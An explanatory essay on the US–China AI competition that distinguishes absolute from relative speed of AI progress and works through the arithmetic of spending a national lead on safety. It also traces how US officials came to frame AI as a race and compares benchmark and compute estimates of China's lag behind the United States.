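# The US–China AI race: absolute speed, relative speed, and whether regulation can slow a rival without losing the lead

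## What is the difference between absolute and relative speed?

Most of the companies that build the world's most capable artificial intelligence (AI) are American or Chinese, and American debate about regulating AI often returns to the competition between the two countries. The usual objection to regulation is that if American companies slow down, Chinese companies will overtake them. Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican quoted in Lawfare, argued that "the way to beat China in the AI race is to outrace them", and contrasted this with European-style rules. The worry is common, and Brookings, a Washington research institute, made it the title of a 2026 podcast episode, *Can we slow down AI without losing to China?*

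The objection treats two quantities as one. Absolute speed is how fast AI capabilities advance, in one country or worldwide. Relative speed is the difference between two countries' rates of advance, which determines whether a lead grows or shrinks. A law that slows American companies but not Chinese ones lowers absolute speed and shifts relative speed in China's favor. If two countries advancing at the same pace both slow by half, absolute speed falls but relative speed stays at zero.

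### Models, compute and companies

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses "general-purpose" for systems that can do many kinds of work, such as writing text and code or producing images. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) defines the frontier by what models can do and sets no threshold of size or training cost, so the boundary moves as the technology improves. A country can therefore fall behind the frontier without losing any ability, if it improves more slowly than the country in front.

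The main US developers are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and Meta and xAI also build models. The main Chinese developers include DeepSeek, Alibaba (which makes the Qwen models), Moonshot AI (Kimi) and Zhipu AI (GLM).

All of them depend on compute, the computing power used to train and run models. Bengio and colleagues report that more compute in training still makes models better, and that models do better on hard problems when they can use more of it while working out an answer. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, points out that compute also helps with research, because a company with more of it can run more experiments at once and more copies of its own models as researchers. Parrack puts the American advantage in compute at about nine to one, while Dan Wang (2026), in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, puts it at about seven to one.

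In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026), the chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, argues for limits on his own industry to slow AI development. He lists the risk that people lose control of AI systems, the misuse of AI for cyberattacks and bioterrorism, and serious economic disruption. He argues that preventing these harms takes time, and that capabilities are improving too quickly for that work to keep up.

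The fear that a model will escape its developer's control is about absolute speed, because such a model would be dangerous whichever country built it and however large the American lead. The fear of Chinese dominance is about relative speed, and it would be just as strong if both countries were advancing slowly. Each side of the debate can be right about the speed it is concerned with, which may be why the two so often talk past each other.

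Deliberately limiting how fast AI capabilities improve, without stopping development, is now called "pacing", though usage varies a little. Parrack uses the term to mean running frontier research below its maximum speed while companies keep selling their existing models. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* uses it to mean controlling when AI above a specified capability level appears in a given jurisdiction, and counts a temporary pause as one way to do this.

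### A gap in time and a gap in capability

Here, a lead is the time, counted in months, since the country in front had the capability that the country behind has now. A capability gap is the difference between the two countries' best models on the same day, measured on some scale of ability. On a graph of capability over time, the lead is the horizontal distance between the two countries' curves and the capability gap is the vertical distance.

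Converting between a gap in capability and a gap in time requires knowing how fast the frontier is moving. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests of AI models into a single index. On that index, the best open-weight models (those whose trained parameters anyone can download and run) have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months, or 8 points, since January 2026. Both groups may include models from either country, but the conversion works the same way when comparing countries. A lag of four months and 8 points implies that the frontier rose by roughly two points a month. If it had risen by one point a month, the same 8 points would have amounted to a lag of eight months.

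Reports on the United States and China use both kinds of measure, often without specifying which. According to Epoch AI, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, and never by less than four. Yet Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) says the gap between the two countries' top models "has closed almost completely". That statement is based on the best American model's 2.7% lead in March 2026 (Business Today, 2026). Analysts at Bloomberg Intelligence gave a different estimate, putting the gap at 6% in June, down from 9% in May (ChinaTechNews.com, *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*, 2026).

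These findings conflict less than they seem to. A percentage difference in test scores measures a gap in capability, and it can be tiny while the lead in time is still several months. It can also shrink because both models answer nearly every question correctly, even if they still differ in what they can do. Stanford HAI warns that AI is advancing faster than the tests used to measure it. So a legislator cannot work out from a gap of 3% in test scores how many months the country could delay without losing its lead.

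A lead is also hard to measure in months, because scores rise in jumps as companies release new models. Suppose a Chinese model scores 140 today, and American models scored 138 ten months ago and 142 six months ago, but none scored exactly 140. China is ten months behind if we compare it with the weaker American model, six if we compare it with the stronger one, and eight if we draw a straight line between the two. The blogger scaling01 describes these three methods in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* and prefers the third. The choice of method can change an estimate by several months, which is a lot when the whole lead is less than a year.

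### Spending a lead

The effect of a slowdown on a lead is simple arithmetic, at least to begin with. Suppose that both countries normally move at the same pace and that the leader is 8 months ahead, where a month means the progress either country makes in one month at full speed. The numbers here are illustrative, not estimates of the actual lead.

If only the leader runs at half speed for 12 months, it makes 6 months of progress while the follower makes 12, so its lead shrinks from 8 months to 2. If both run at half speed, each makes 6 months of progress and the gap is still 8 months of normal progress, but the follower, moving at half speed, now needs 16 calendar months to cover it. The table also shows the two remaining combinations. Its last column assumes that the follower stays at the same speed afterwards.

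| Over 12 months | Leader's progress | Follower's progress | Gap at the end | Calendar time for the follower to reach the leader's position at that point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both at full speed | 12 | 12 | 8 | 8 months |
| Leader alone at half speed | 6 | 12 | 2 | 2 months |
| Follower alone at half speed | 12 | 6 | 14 | 28 months |
| Both at half speed | 6 | 6 | 8 | 16 months |

If the leader starts L months ahead and moves at speed a while the follower moves at speed b, both as fractions of normal speed, the lead after T months is L + (a − b) × T. When the leader is slower, its lead runs out after L ÷ (b − a) months. A leader that starts 8 months ahead of a follower at full speed can stop for 8 months, run at half speed for 16, or at three-quarters speed for 32 before its lead runs out.

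In all three cases the leader ends up exactly 8 months behind where it would otherwise have been. A milder slowdown lasts longer, but the total delay is still limited to the 8-month lead. Once the follower has caught up, it sets the pace of the world's frontier, and the former leader holds back only itself if it continues to go slowly. A unilateral slowdown can therefore reduce the world's absolute speed only for as long as the lead lasts. A joint slowdown has no such arithmetic limit, because neither country gives up any lead, so whatever ends it will be political.

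After the leader has spent its 12 months at half speed, the follower is where the leader was 4 months earlier, because the leader has been taking two months to do one month's work. The lead is therefore 4 months by the calendar definition, but the follower is moving at full speed and will reach the leader's present position in 2 months. When the two countries move at different speeds, calendar months overstate the lead of the country that has slowed, which is why the lead is counted in months of normal progress.

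Greenblatt (2025) treats a lead as this kind of budget in a set of plans for handling dangerous AI. In one plan, the US government secures a lead of one to three years and devotes it to safety. In a less favorable one, a single company has a lead of two to nine months to use. The plan that relies on strong international cooperation allows ten years.

The sums above also assume that the two countries have the same normal pace and that neither affects the other's. Both assumptions can be challenged. Parrack estimates that a leading American company has about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart, and that at equal capability this might make its research 1.9 times as fast. If that held for the countries as a whole, the United States at half speed would move at 0.95 times China's pace and lose about two and a half weeks of its lead in a year, instead of six months. But 1.9 is a rough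 estimate, and Parrack also considers ways the advantage could fail, such as China pooling its compute when American companies cannot, or chip export controls failing.

The other assumption, that the follower's speed doesn't depend on the leader's, is doubtful because followers learn from leaders. They can copy methods and train on the outputs of a stronger model, which researchers call distillation, so in the notation above, b falls when a falls. The AI Futures Project puts the raw American lead at 4 to 8 months but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States stopped, since China would have less to learn from.

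### When AI speeds up AI research

So far a month of progress has been a fixed amount, but that may change because companies now use AI models to help build the next generation, a process called recursive self-improvement. Bengio and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that progress up to 2030 could plausibly slow, continue at recent rates, or accelerate dramatically if AI began to speed up AI research. By September, Amodei was writing that the acceleration had begun roughly that summer.

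Take the same 8-month lead, and suppose that the follower repeats the leader's path exactly, 8 months later. Suppose also that each country's pace doubles every 8 months as its models take over more of the research. At the start the gap is 8 months of normal progress. Over the next 8 months the leader makes 16 months' worth while the follower makes 8, and the gap is 16. Over the 8 months after that the leader makes 32 and the follower 16, and the gap is 32. The lead has been 8 months the whole time. The gap in capability has quadrupled. (These numbers too are only illustrative; nobody knows the real doubling time, or whether there is a steady one.)

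If the leader in such a world runs at half speed through the last of those 8-month stretches, it makes 16 months of normal progress instead of 32, and finishes 16 months of normal progress ahead of the follower. By then the follower has reached the stage at which research runs at four times the normal pace, so it needs 4 months to cover that distance. The leader has lost 4 months of its lead, the same as it would have at a steady pace, but those 4 months now contain 16 months of normal progress. This strengthens the arguments both for and against slowing down. The leader gives up more capability for each month it slows, but each month at full speed also brings more new capability that its safety researchers have had no time to examine.

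The assumption that the follower repeats the leader's path favors the follower. Running AI takes compute, so if AI does much of the research, a country with far less compute may reach the same stage later and then speed up less than the leader did. The lead in months would then grow too.

### Amodei's two years

Amodei gave an early, plain account of spending a lead in an interview with ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast, in early 2025. The Chinese company DeepSeek had just released R1, a model strong enough to make many Americans ask whether their country was still ahead. The interviewer, Jordan Schneider, asked how Amodei could want to hold China back after warning for years about the dangers of racing.

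People had argued against AI legislation on the ground that China would jump ahead if the United States slowed itself down, and Amodei called that argument "absolutely correct". If the two countries were neck and neck, he said, both would have strong economic and military reasons to keep going, and neither could stop to check what it had built without risking its position. A lead would allow time for those checks. "Let's say we're two years ahead," he said; the United States could perhaps use six months of that to make sure its systems were safe and still be in front.

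He then said that a leader can stay ahead by accelerating or by holding its rival back. He expected to need some of both, but accelerating leaves a country less time to be careful about safety. Holding the rival back, by restricting the sale of advanced chips, widens the gap without using up that time. In the terms used here, he wanted to improve relative speed without raising absolute speed.

Amodei was less hopeful that the two countries would slow down together. He pointed out that one law can bind all American companies, so each knows its competitors face the same rules, but no such law binds the United States and China. He thought cooperation was worth attempting but doubted that the two rivals would hold back without far stronger evidence of danger than anyone then had.

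The two-year lead was only an example, and the plan is sensitive to its length. Taking six months from a 24-month lead leaves a year and a half. Typical estimates in 2026 are shorter, at 4 to 8 months from the AI Futures Project and six to nine from Wang, and taking six months from a seven-month lead leaves one. Amodei also runs a company that competes with Chinese developers and would gain from restrictions on them, though this doesn't affect the arithmetic. He said himself that the plan might be futile. His later essays go further towards slowing development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still rejects a halt but calls for speed limits, and for coordination with China alongside export controls.

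### Four options

A leading country that fears both losing control of AI and losing to its rival has, broadly, four options. It can race, keeping absolute speed as high as possible and hoping that safety work keeps up. It can slow down alone and lose some of its lead. It can slow the rival, through export controls or by making its own models and methods harder to copy, which protects the lead but leaves its own speed as dangerous as before. Or the two countries can slow down together, which reduces absolute speed and preserves the gap, if each can tell whether the other is complying.

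The options can also be combined. In 2025, Amodei described slowing the rival first, so that the leader would have a large enough lead to slow down on its own.

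## How did leaders come to describe AI as a race with China?

Politicians in both American parties now describe AI as a race with China. *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a critical history in the AI news publication Transformer, dates American fears of losing such a race to 2017, when the Chinese government published a national AI plan. Since then, leaders have continued to call it a race but have changed their minds about what winning would mean.

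### China's plan and the American reply

In July 2017 China's State Council, the country's cabinet, issued its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan. The council called AI "a new focus of international competition" and aimed to build a "first-mover advantage" for China (DigiChina, *Full Translation*, 2017). It wanted Chinese AI to match the most advanced in the world by 2020, some Chinese technologies to lead the world by 2025, and China to be "the world's primary AI innovation center" by 2030.

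These goals are about relative speed, because a country that starts behind can rise in rank only by advancing faster than the countries ahead of it. The council admitted that China was starting behind and lacked major original results in areas including basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips. In its passage on competition, the council referred to "the world's major developed countries" and named no single rival. It also warned of harm to employment and privacy, and wanted the development of AI to be "safe, reliable, and controllable".

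An influential American reply came in March 2021 from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), set up by Congress and chaired by Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google. Its *Final Report Executive Summary* warned that China had "the might, talent, and ambition" to overtake the United States within a decade if trends did not change. In *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, Schmidt and his vice chair, Robert Work, wrote that the United States should "race together with partners" on projects such as vaccines, but had to win the competition with China.

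The commission's proposals addressed both absolute and relative speed. It wanted the government to double civilian funding for AI research every year, reaching $32 billion in 2026, which would raise absolute speed. It also wanted Washington and its allies to coordinate export controls on chipmaking equipment, which would hold China back. It set a minimum lead in chips rather than in AI itself, saying the United States should stay "at least two generations ahead of China" in the most advanced microelectronics. A generation is one round of improvement in how companies make chips.

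### "As large of a lead as possible"

Eighteen months later, the Biden administration stopped naming a target size for the US lead. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, described the change on September 16, 2022, at a summit of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a private successor to the commission that Schmidt also chaired. In the export controls section of *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (2022), he called the older approach a "sliding scale" on which "we need to stay only a couple of generations ahead". For foundational technologies such as advanced logic and memory chips, he said, "we must maintain as large of a lead as possible."

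Sullivan called the old aim one of "relative" advantage, which is a little confusing because both the old aim and the new one concern relative speed. On a sliding scale, the chips that China may buy improve as the best American chips improve. Once the lead reaches a chosen size, the two countries can advance at the same pace. A policy of the largest possible lead sets no limit on the gap, so it requires China to advance more slowly than the United States indefinitely.

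The difference matters to anyone who hopes to use part of a lead for safety. A country that needs to be two generations ahead can give up one if it is three ahead, but a country that wants the largest possible lead never has any to spare. Sullivan was talking about chips, however, and a government might want the largest possible lead in chips so that it can develop models more slowly. Amodei's 2025 plan was close to this. The month after Sullivan's speech, the administration restricted China's access to advanced chips and the equipment for making them.

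The claims grew stronger after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Transformer describes how Washington policy circles took up the idea of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the mental work humans do. In this account, AGI might arrive soon and suddenly, and the first country to have it would gain lasting dominance, so a lead of a few months could be decisive. The commission had written only of "significant first-mover advantages".

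After leaving office, Sullivan questioned the metaphor in *Foreign Affairs*, writing that American policy had long assumed China was "running the same race as the United States, just a few steps behind". He asked for "a clear definition of success". His own 2022 formula, that the lead should be as large as possible, had not supplied one, because nobody can tell when a lead has reached that point.

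### What counts as winning

On the first day of his second term, in January 2025, Donald Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI, which had required companies to report on safety. DeepSeek released R1 the same day. David Sacks, then the White House's "AI czar", said R1 proved Trump right, because Biden's order had "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same". This objection is about relative speed, so it applies to rules that bind only American companies, but not to a rule that China also followed.

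In July 2025, the White House published *America's AI Action Plan*, which begins by declaring the country "in a race to achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence". The White House proposed to remove regulatory barriers, speed up data center construction and discourage state AI laws, which would raise absolute speed in order to win on relative speed. It also compared the contest to the space race, a comparison NSCAI had rejected four years earlier. In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, the law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) object that competition in AI has no clear end comparable to reaching the Moon.

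Trump's advisers also had a different idea of victory. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, called imminent AGI "a distraction", and Sacks said that winning means "the world runs on the American technology stack". By that measure, the leader is the country whose chips, models and technical standards most of the world uses, even if its models are a few months behind. Selling advanced chips to China helps a rival if the first country to reach AGI wins, but it can count as a success if market share decides the winner, because it keeps Chinese developers dependent on American chips. Sacks argued for roughly the second view. Two administrations could therefore invoke the same race and reach nearly opposite conclusions about chip sales.

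Other members of the administration talked more plainly about speed. Vice President JD Vance warned that if the United States paused for safety, Americans could end up "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I.", a claim about both absolute and relative speed. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth also addressed both. He asserted that in military AI "speed wins", and was unusually direct about the trade-off, saying that the risks of going too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not quite do what its makers intend. Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, addressed only relative speed when he warned that a country that falls behind China in AI will "fall behind everywhere", without saying how fast the United States has to go.

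### China in the fight over state laws

The idea of a race with China has had its most practical use in arguments over state legislation. Several states have written their own AI laws, and much of the industry wants Congress to override them with federal law (pre-emption).

In 2024 California's legislature considered SB 1047, which would have required companies to test powerful AI models for safety before releasing them. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". In 2025, when Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state regulation of AI, the moratorium's supporters made the same argument. Arbel and Tokson quote the head of an industry association, who called the moratorium "important in the race against China", and a lobbyist who complained that "a fractured, state-by-state system will only slow us down".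 The American Edge Project, an advocacy group that Meta funds, ran television and Facebook advertisements about protecting America's competitive edge.

Each claim concerns both absolute and relative speed, and combines two arguments. The first is against having fifty different state laws, a problem that a single federal law would solve, even a strict one. The second is against any law that slows American companies down, and it applies equally to a federal law and to California's. Complaints about a "fractured" system support only the first argument, while a moratorium on state laws with no federal standard to replace them makes sense mainly on the second. The slogans also include no estimate of how many months are at stake. A requirement to test a model before release may delay the release by some weeks without delaying the research behind it.

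### September 2026

On September 12, 2026, Amodei called for the industry to slow down, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk publicly agreed. Trump responded the next day that the United States was ahead of China and that "I want to keep it that way because whoever wins AI wins" (ChinaTechNews.com, *Trump downplays AI curbs as US races China for tech lead*, 2026). On September 14, he repeated the point on Truth Social: "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS! We are leading China, and all others" (Scribner, *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only "guardrail" AI needs*, 2026).

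That claim is only about relative speed, so it gives no reason to refuse a joint slowdown. AsiaOne's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026) reports that Trump also said winning would help address the risks of AI. A stronger American AI industry might help repel Chinese cyberattacks, for example, but winning would not help prevent an American company from losing control of its own model.

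Trump also made an argument that didn't depend on China. Stan (2026) reports in *"I am the Hoax Buster," Trump says of AI safety fears* that he spent that Monday calling AI risk a hoax. Chitwood (2026), in *Trump Says the Only AI Guardrail Needed*, gives more of the Truth Social post, in which Trump complained of a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centers that pleased only China. If the risks are a hoax, there is no reason to slow down, even without a Chinese rival. The race matters much more to the arguments of politicians who think the dangers are real.

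Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, is one of them. *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, cites Axios for remarks Johnson made on the same Sunday as Trump's. Johnson said that Congress would not lead the way in regulating AI safety, though he accepted the need for guardrails to stop AI from running out of control. He also said that losing the American edge to China would be a "national security threat". Johnson therefore addressed both absolute and relative speed, but left open what should happen if a guardrail reduces the US lead.

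Sacks, who had left his White House post by then, addressed only absolute speed. According to Scribner, he replied to Altman and Amodei that they could control the pace of AI without any regulatory framework. No law makes a company train new models as fast as it can, but a company that slows down alone loses ground to its American competitors, which is why Amodei wants limits that bind all of them. Sacks's reply is also hard to reconcile with his complaint in January 2025 that Biden's order held American companies back while China went ahead, because China would gain just as much from a voluntary American slowdown as from one required by law.

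In a post on X that spring, quoted by Transformer, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that "the real threat to AI safety" was letting any country other than the United States set the global standard. This treats safety as a question of which country leads and ignores the possibility that the leader's own pace is dangerous. Around the same time, the Wall Street Journal reported that Washington and Beijing were considering official talks on AI, with Bessent leading the American side.

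Trump took the argument to the United Nations General Assembly on September 22. He rejected any attempt to "construct a globalist scheme" to control AI and said, "I'm not going to stifle growth" (Xinhua, *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI*, 2026). He also promised that the United States would keep leading the world in AI safely and responsibly, with the Department of Justice monitoring. Datoc (2026), in *Trump rejects 'globalist' control of artificial intelligence*, interpreted this to mean that the country would keep racing for undisputed leadership. *Trump renames artificial intelligence as 'super intelligence', rejects international regulation of AI* (The New Indian Express, 2026) adds that he likened warnings about AI to warnings about climate change.

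Trump's speech covered both absolute and relative speed, but its objection to stifling growth is about absolute speed. The fear of falling behind is a weaker objection to an international rule than to a purely American law, because an international rule could bind China as well. Trump's audience included people who wanted such a rule. *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Amodei and Altman were on their way to the UN to ask for oversight. Trump was due to meet Xi Jinping, China's president, within days.

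### Did companies sell the race to Washington?

Critics have long suspected that technology companies promote the race because it helps them avoid regulation. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, made this argument in 2023, mostly with examples from antitrust and privacy law. In 2018 a news photographer photographed Mark Zuckerberg's notes for a congressional hearing, which included a response to any proposal to break up Facebook: "break up strengthens Chinese companies". In 2021 a group of former defense and intelligence officials warned in a letter that antitrust bills would hurt the United States in its competition with China. Politico found that all twelve signatories had ties to organizations funded by or linked to large technology companies. The institute points out that the Chinese government was itself tightening antitrust enforcement against Alibaba and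 Tencent at the time, and writing new data protection rules.

Transformer extends the charge to AI developers. In 2017, according to the New Yorker, Altman told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up. One official later concluded that the claim "was just being used as a sales pitch". When the White House asked for comments on its Action Plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and tied every proposal to it, including looser copyright limits on training data.

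Arbel and Tokson worry more about the story's effects than about who started it. They think it gives companies "a convenient alibi" for neglecting safety and may bring about the contest it describes, as each government takes the other's investment for a threat and invests more. At least one anecdote supports their concern about safety. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was at a conference in Shanghai when the Action Plan came out. A Chinese participant told the meeting that the plan's opening line made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails.

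Almost everyone in this debate has an interest in the outcome, and not only the people who talk about a race:

- AI developers gain from light regulation, government contracts and limits on Chinese competitors. A developer that asks for common rules may gain too, if the rules hold back its rivals.
- Chip sellers gain from access to Chinese customers, and Nvidia has called export controls "misguided".
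- Investors gain when spending on AI grows. Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman started a political fund that raised over $100 million to support candidates who favor the industry. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who wrote in 2024 that "the free world's very survival" was at stake, now runs a fund of more than $1.5 billion that invests mainly in energy companies, chips and data centers.
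- Government advisers have had such interests as well. NSCAI's members included executives from Oracle, Microsoft and Amazon, as Axios' *China will dominate AI unless U.S. invests more, commission warns* (2021) noted, and David Sacks has invested in Palantir, Meta, Amazon and xAI.
- The critics have backers of their own. Coefficient Giving, a foundation concerned with catastrophic risks, is Transformer's main funder. It once gave OpenAI $30 million and has close links with Anthropic.

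The critics show convincingly that companies have used the race to argue for things they wanted anyway. They show less convincingly that these arguments are why Washington believes in the race. Much of Transformer's evidence on influence consists of contracts, donations and officials' former jobs, which could mean that lobbying worked or that officials already agreed. Companies' interests also conflict. Anthropic wanted tighter chip controls and Nvidia wanted looser ones, and each could present its preference as the way to win.

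The usual reply to the critics is that the rivalry is real, whoever gains from talking about it. China's own 2017 plan is good evidence for this, since in it the State Council wrote of seizing "the strategic initiative" in AI and using the technology to strengthen national defense. Transformer accepts that some believers in the race have legitimate concerns. Its main factual objection is that China's government shows little sign of racing toward AGI specifically. A country can compete hard for industrial and military strength without doing that, so the rivalry may be real while the race to AGI is mostly an American perception.

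Even if the rivalry is real, it doesn't follow that a particular rule would make the United States lose. Breaking up Facebook, requiring consent for facial recognition and testing models before release would affect different activities, and the first two have little to do with the speed of frontier research. Anyone who cites China as a reason to reject a rule still has to show how much the rule would slow American developers, whether it would also slow Chinese ones, and how large the American lead is.

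## How far ahead is the United States, and in what?

Estimates from November 2026 put the best American models roughly six to nine months ahead of the best Chinese ones. Dan Wang gave that range in Freedom Frequency, and later that month Ahmed (2026) wrote in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind. In July, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) had said the lead was gone, just after the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which beat the best American models in a test of building web pages. Some of this disagreement may reflect real change between July and November, but much of it comes from how analysts convert test scores into months.

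### From test scores to months

Epoch AI measures the lead by release dates. DeepSeek-V3.2, for example, came out on December 1, 2025 and scored 144.6 on Epoch's index. OpenAI's o3 had passed that score in April, so the Chinese model was about seven and a half months behind. Epoch AI finds that every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American. By its measure, the lead has averaged seven months, with a maximum of 14.

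These figures are approximate. Epoch AI's uncertainty range for DeepSeek-V3.2 spans six points, from 141 to 147. Epoch AI also finds that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so six points is about five months of progress. The uncertainty in one model's score can therefore be nearly as large as the lead.

The US government runs its own tests at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's standards institute, NIST. According to NIST, the White House's 2025 Action Plan directed CAISI to evaluate leading Chinese models.

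CAISI (2026) estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty together from test results. It gives the chance that model i solves task j as σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where θᵢ is the model's ability, δⱼ is the task's difficulty, and σ is an S-shaped curve that turns the difference into a probability. A model has an even chance of solving a task whose difficulty equals its ability. CAISI fitted this formula to results from 35 models on 16 sets of tests and plotted each model's ability against its release date. By this measure, DeepSeek V4 Pro, which CAISI tested in April 2026, was about eight months behind the American frontier.

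On CAISI's scale, DeepSeek V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. GPT-5.5 would solve about 93% of the tasks that DeepSeek V4 had an even chance of solving.

DeepSeek's own results suggested a lag of only two months. DeepSeek chose which tests to report, while CAISI committed to its list in advance. CAISI also included two sets of unpublished tasks, which developers could not easily have trained on. The gap between the models varied by test. On one high school mathematics test, DeepSeek V4 scored 97% and GPT-5.5 scored 100%, but on PortBench, CAISI's private test of rewriting programs in another programming language, DeepSeek V4 scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%.

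CAISI tested Zhipu's GLM-5.2 after its release in June. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) puts the model's overall ability on par with that of GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, and its cybersecurity ability on par with that of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. Measured by release date, GLM-5.2 lags by six months overall and four months in cybersecurity.

Kimi K3 divided analysts more than any other Chinese model. It ranked third in the world on an index from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models. By scaling01's calculation, K3 was only 1.2 to 1.6 months behind on that index, but 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on a score using Epoch's method. Short coding problems and agent tasks, in which a model carries out a series of steps on its own, make up 58% of Artificial Analysis's index. Epoch's method accounts for each test's difficulty, and K3 did worse at research-level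 mathematics than GPT-5.2 Pro, which was then seven months old.

Other observers were just as divided. Interconnects' *Kimi K3* (2026) estimated the gap at perhaps three to five months, down from a debated six to nine months. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute wrote that China had caught up, according to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*.

The smallest published gaps are percentages, including Stanford's figure of 2.7% for March 2026. That figure comes from Arena, a site where people compare two models' answers and choose the better one. ciw.news' *China closes the AI model gap but trails the U.S. on investment* (2026) reports the underlying scores as 1,503 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 1,464 for the Chinese model Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview. The difference of 39 points is 2.7% of the lower score, but this percentage means little because Arena's scale,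 like the one used to rate chess players, has no natural zero. Adding 1,000 to every score would shrink the percentage without changing either model. A 39-point lead implies that people would prefer the American model's answer about 56% of the time.

### What the tests can miss

All these methods compare models that outsiders can test, which may not include the strongest American ones. Tang Jie, Zhipu's co-founder and chief AI scientist, warned in eWeek's *China's AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* that the gap "may in fact be widening" because American companies have many unreleased models, while Chinese developers have published many of their best. This is a notable admission from a Chinese developer, though Tang cannot see inside American companies either.

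Anthropic's staff had access to a version of Claude Mythos Preview from February 24, 2026, but the company didn't announce the model until April 7, and then only for selected organizations. Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, went on general sale in June. An analyst's choice of starting date can therefore change the estimated lead by more than three months. scaling01 also thinks that American companies test their models for safety more thoroughly before release, which could hide another month of their lead.

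Developers can also tune a model for well-known tests. K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 benchmarks Moonshot reported, and the stronger Fable 5 on 12. But scaling01 found no cybersecurity, biology or chemistry tests among them. The British and American government institutes jointly tested K3's hacking skills and found it well behind the leading American models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The Decoder suggests distillation may be the reason, since a model trained on another model's answers may learn common skills more easily than rare ones.

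In cybersecurity, too, a lag of a few months can mean a large gap in capability. GLM-5.2's lag was four months by CAISI's measure, shorter than its lag overall. On ExploitBench, which scores how far a model gets in turning a known software flaw into a working attack, GLM-5.2 scored 21 and Mythos Preview scored 57. Mythos Preview came out only two months after the American model that GLM-5.2 matched. By October the lag may have been longer. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put the best open-weight model six to seven months behind the best closed ones in cybersecurity.

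The gap between open and closed models differs from the gap between China and the United States, although analysts sometimes use one as a stand-in for the other because most of China's leading models are open-weight. Alibaba has offered some of its Qwen models only as an online service, and OpenAI has published an open-weight model. Open-weight models are also easier to test, since CAISI can download and run them without the developer's help.

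### Seven times the compute

The United States has a larger lead over China in compute than in test scores. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including Chinese-made chips. The ratio is about seven to one, the same as Wang's figure and a little below Parrack's nine to one.

This ratio can be converted roughly into time. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that the amount of new AI computing capacity added worldwide doubles every nine months. If America's total has grown at the same rate, then a little over two years ago the United States had as much compute as China has now. In models, Chinese developers are well under a year behind. Federal agencies have accused six Chinese companies of training on American models, but *Chinese AI labs are tightening the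 gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that analysts also credit the companies with using their compute more efficiently.

Epoch counts chips by location, so its figure for China's share leaves out chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. ChinaTechNews' *The China syndrome threatens America's AI lead even with chip controls* (2026) cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that remote access supplies a quarter of China's AI compute. Including it would raise China's share from 10% to about 13% and reduce the American advantage to between five and six to one. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026) reported a forecast in October, before Washington tightened its rules, that this rented compute would grow from the equivalent of one million Nvidia H100 chips in 2026 to 2.8 million by the end of 2027.

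National totals also hide differences between companies. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in a year as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined. Huawei's data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is one of China's biggest, but it has only 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) expect Horinger to stay far behind until at least 2028.

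China cannot yet close the gap with its own chips. Huawei, its leading designer of AI chips, makes fewer than Nvidia, and each one is less powerful. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) combines these two differences and estimates that Huawei will produce about 4% as much compute as Nvidia. Epoch thinks that figure could fall to about 1% by 2028 if Huawei cannot get foreign memory chips. Wang expects Chinese chips to take at least another decade to approach the best American ones. Both forecasts depend partly on export controls, so they could change with American policy.

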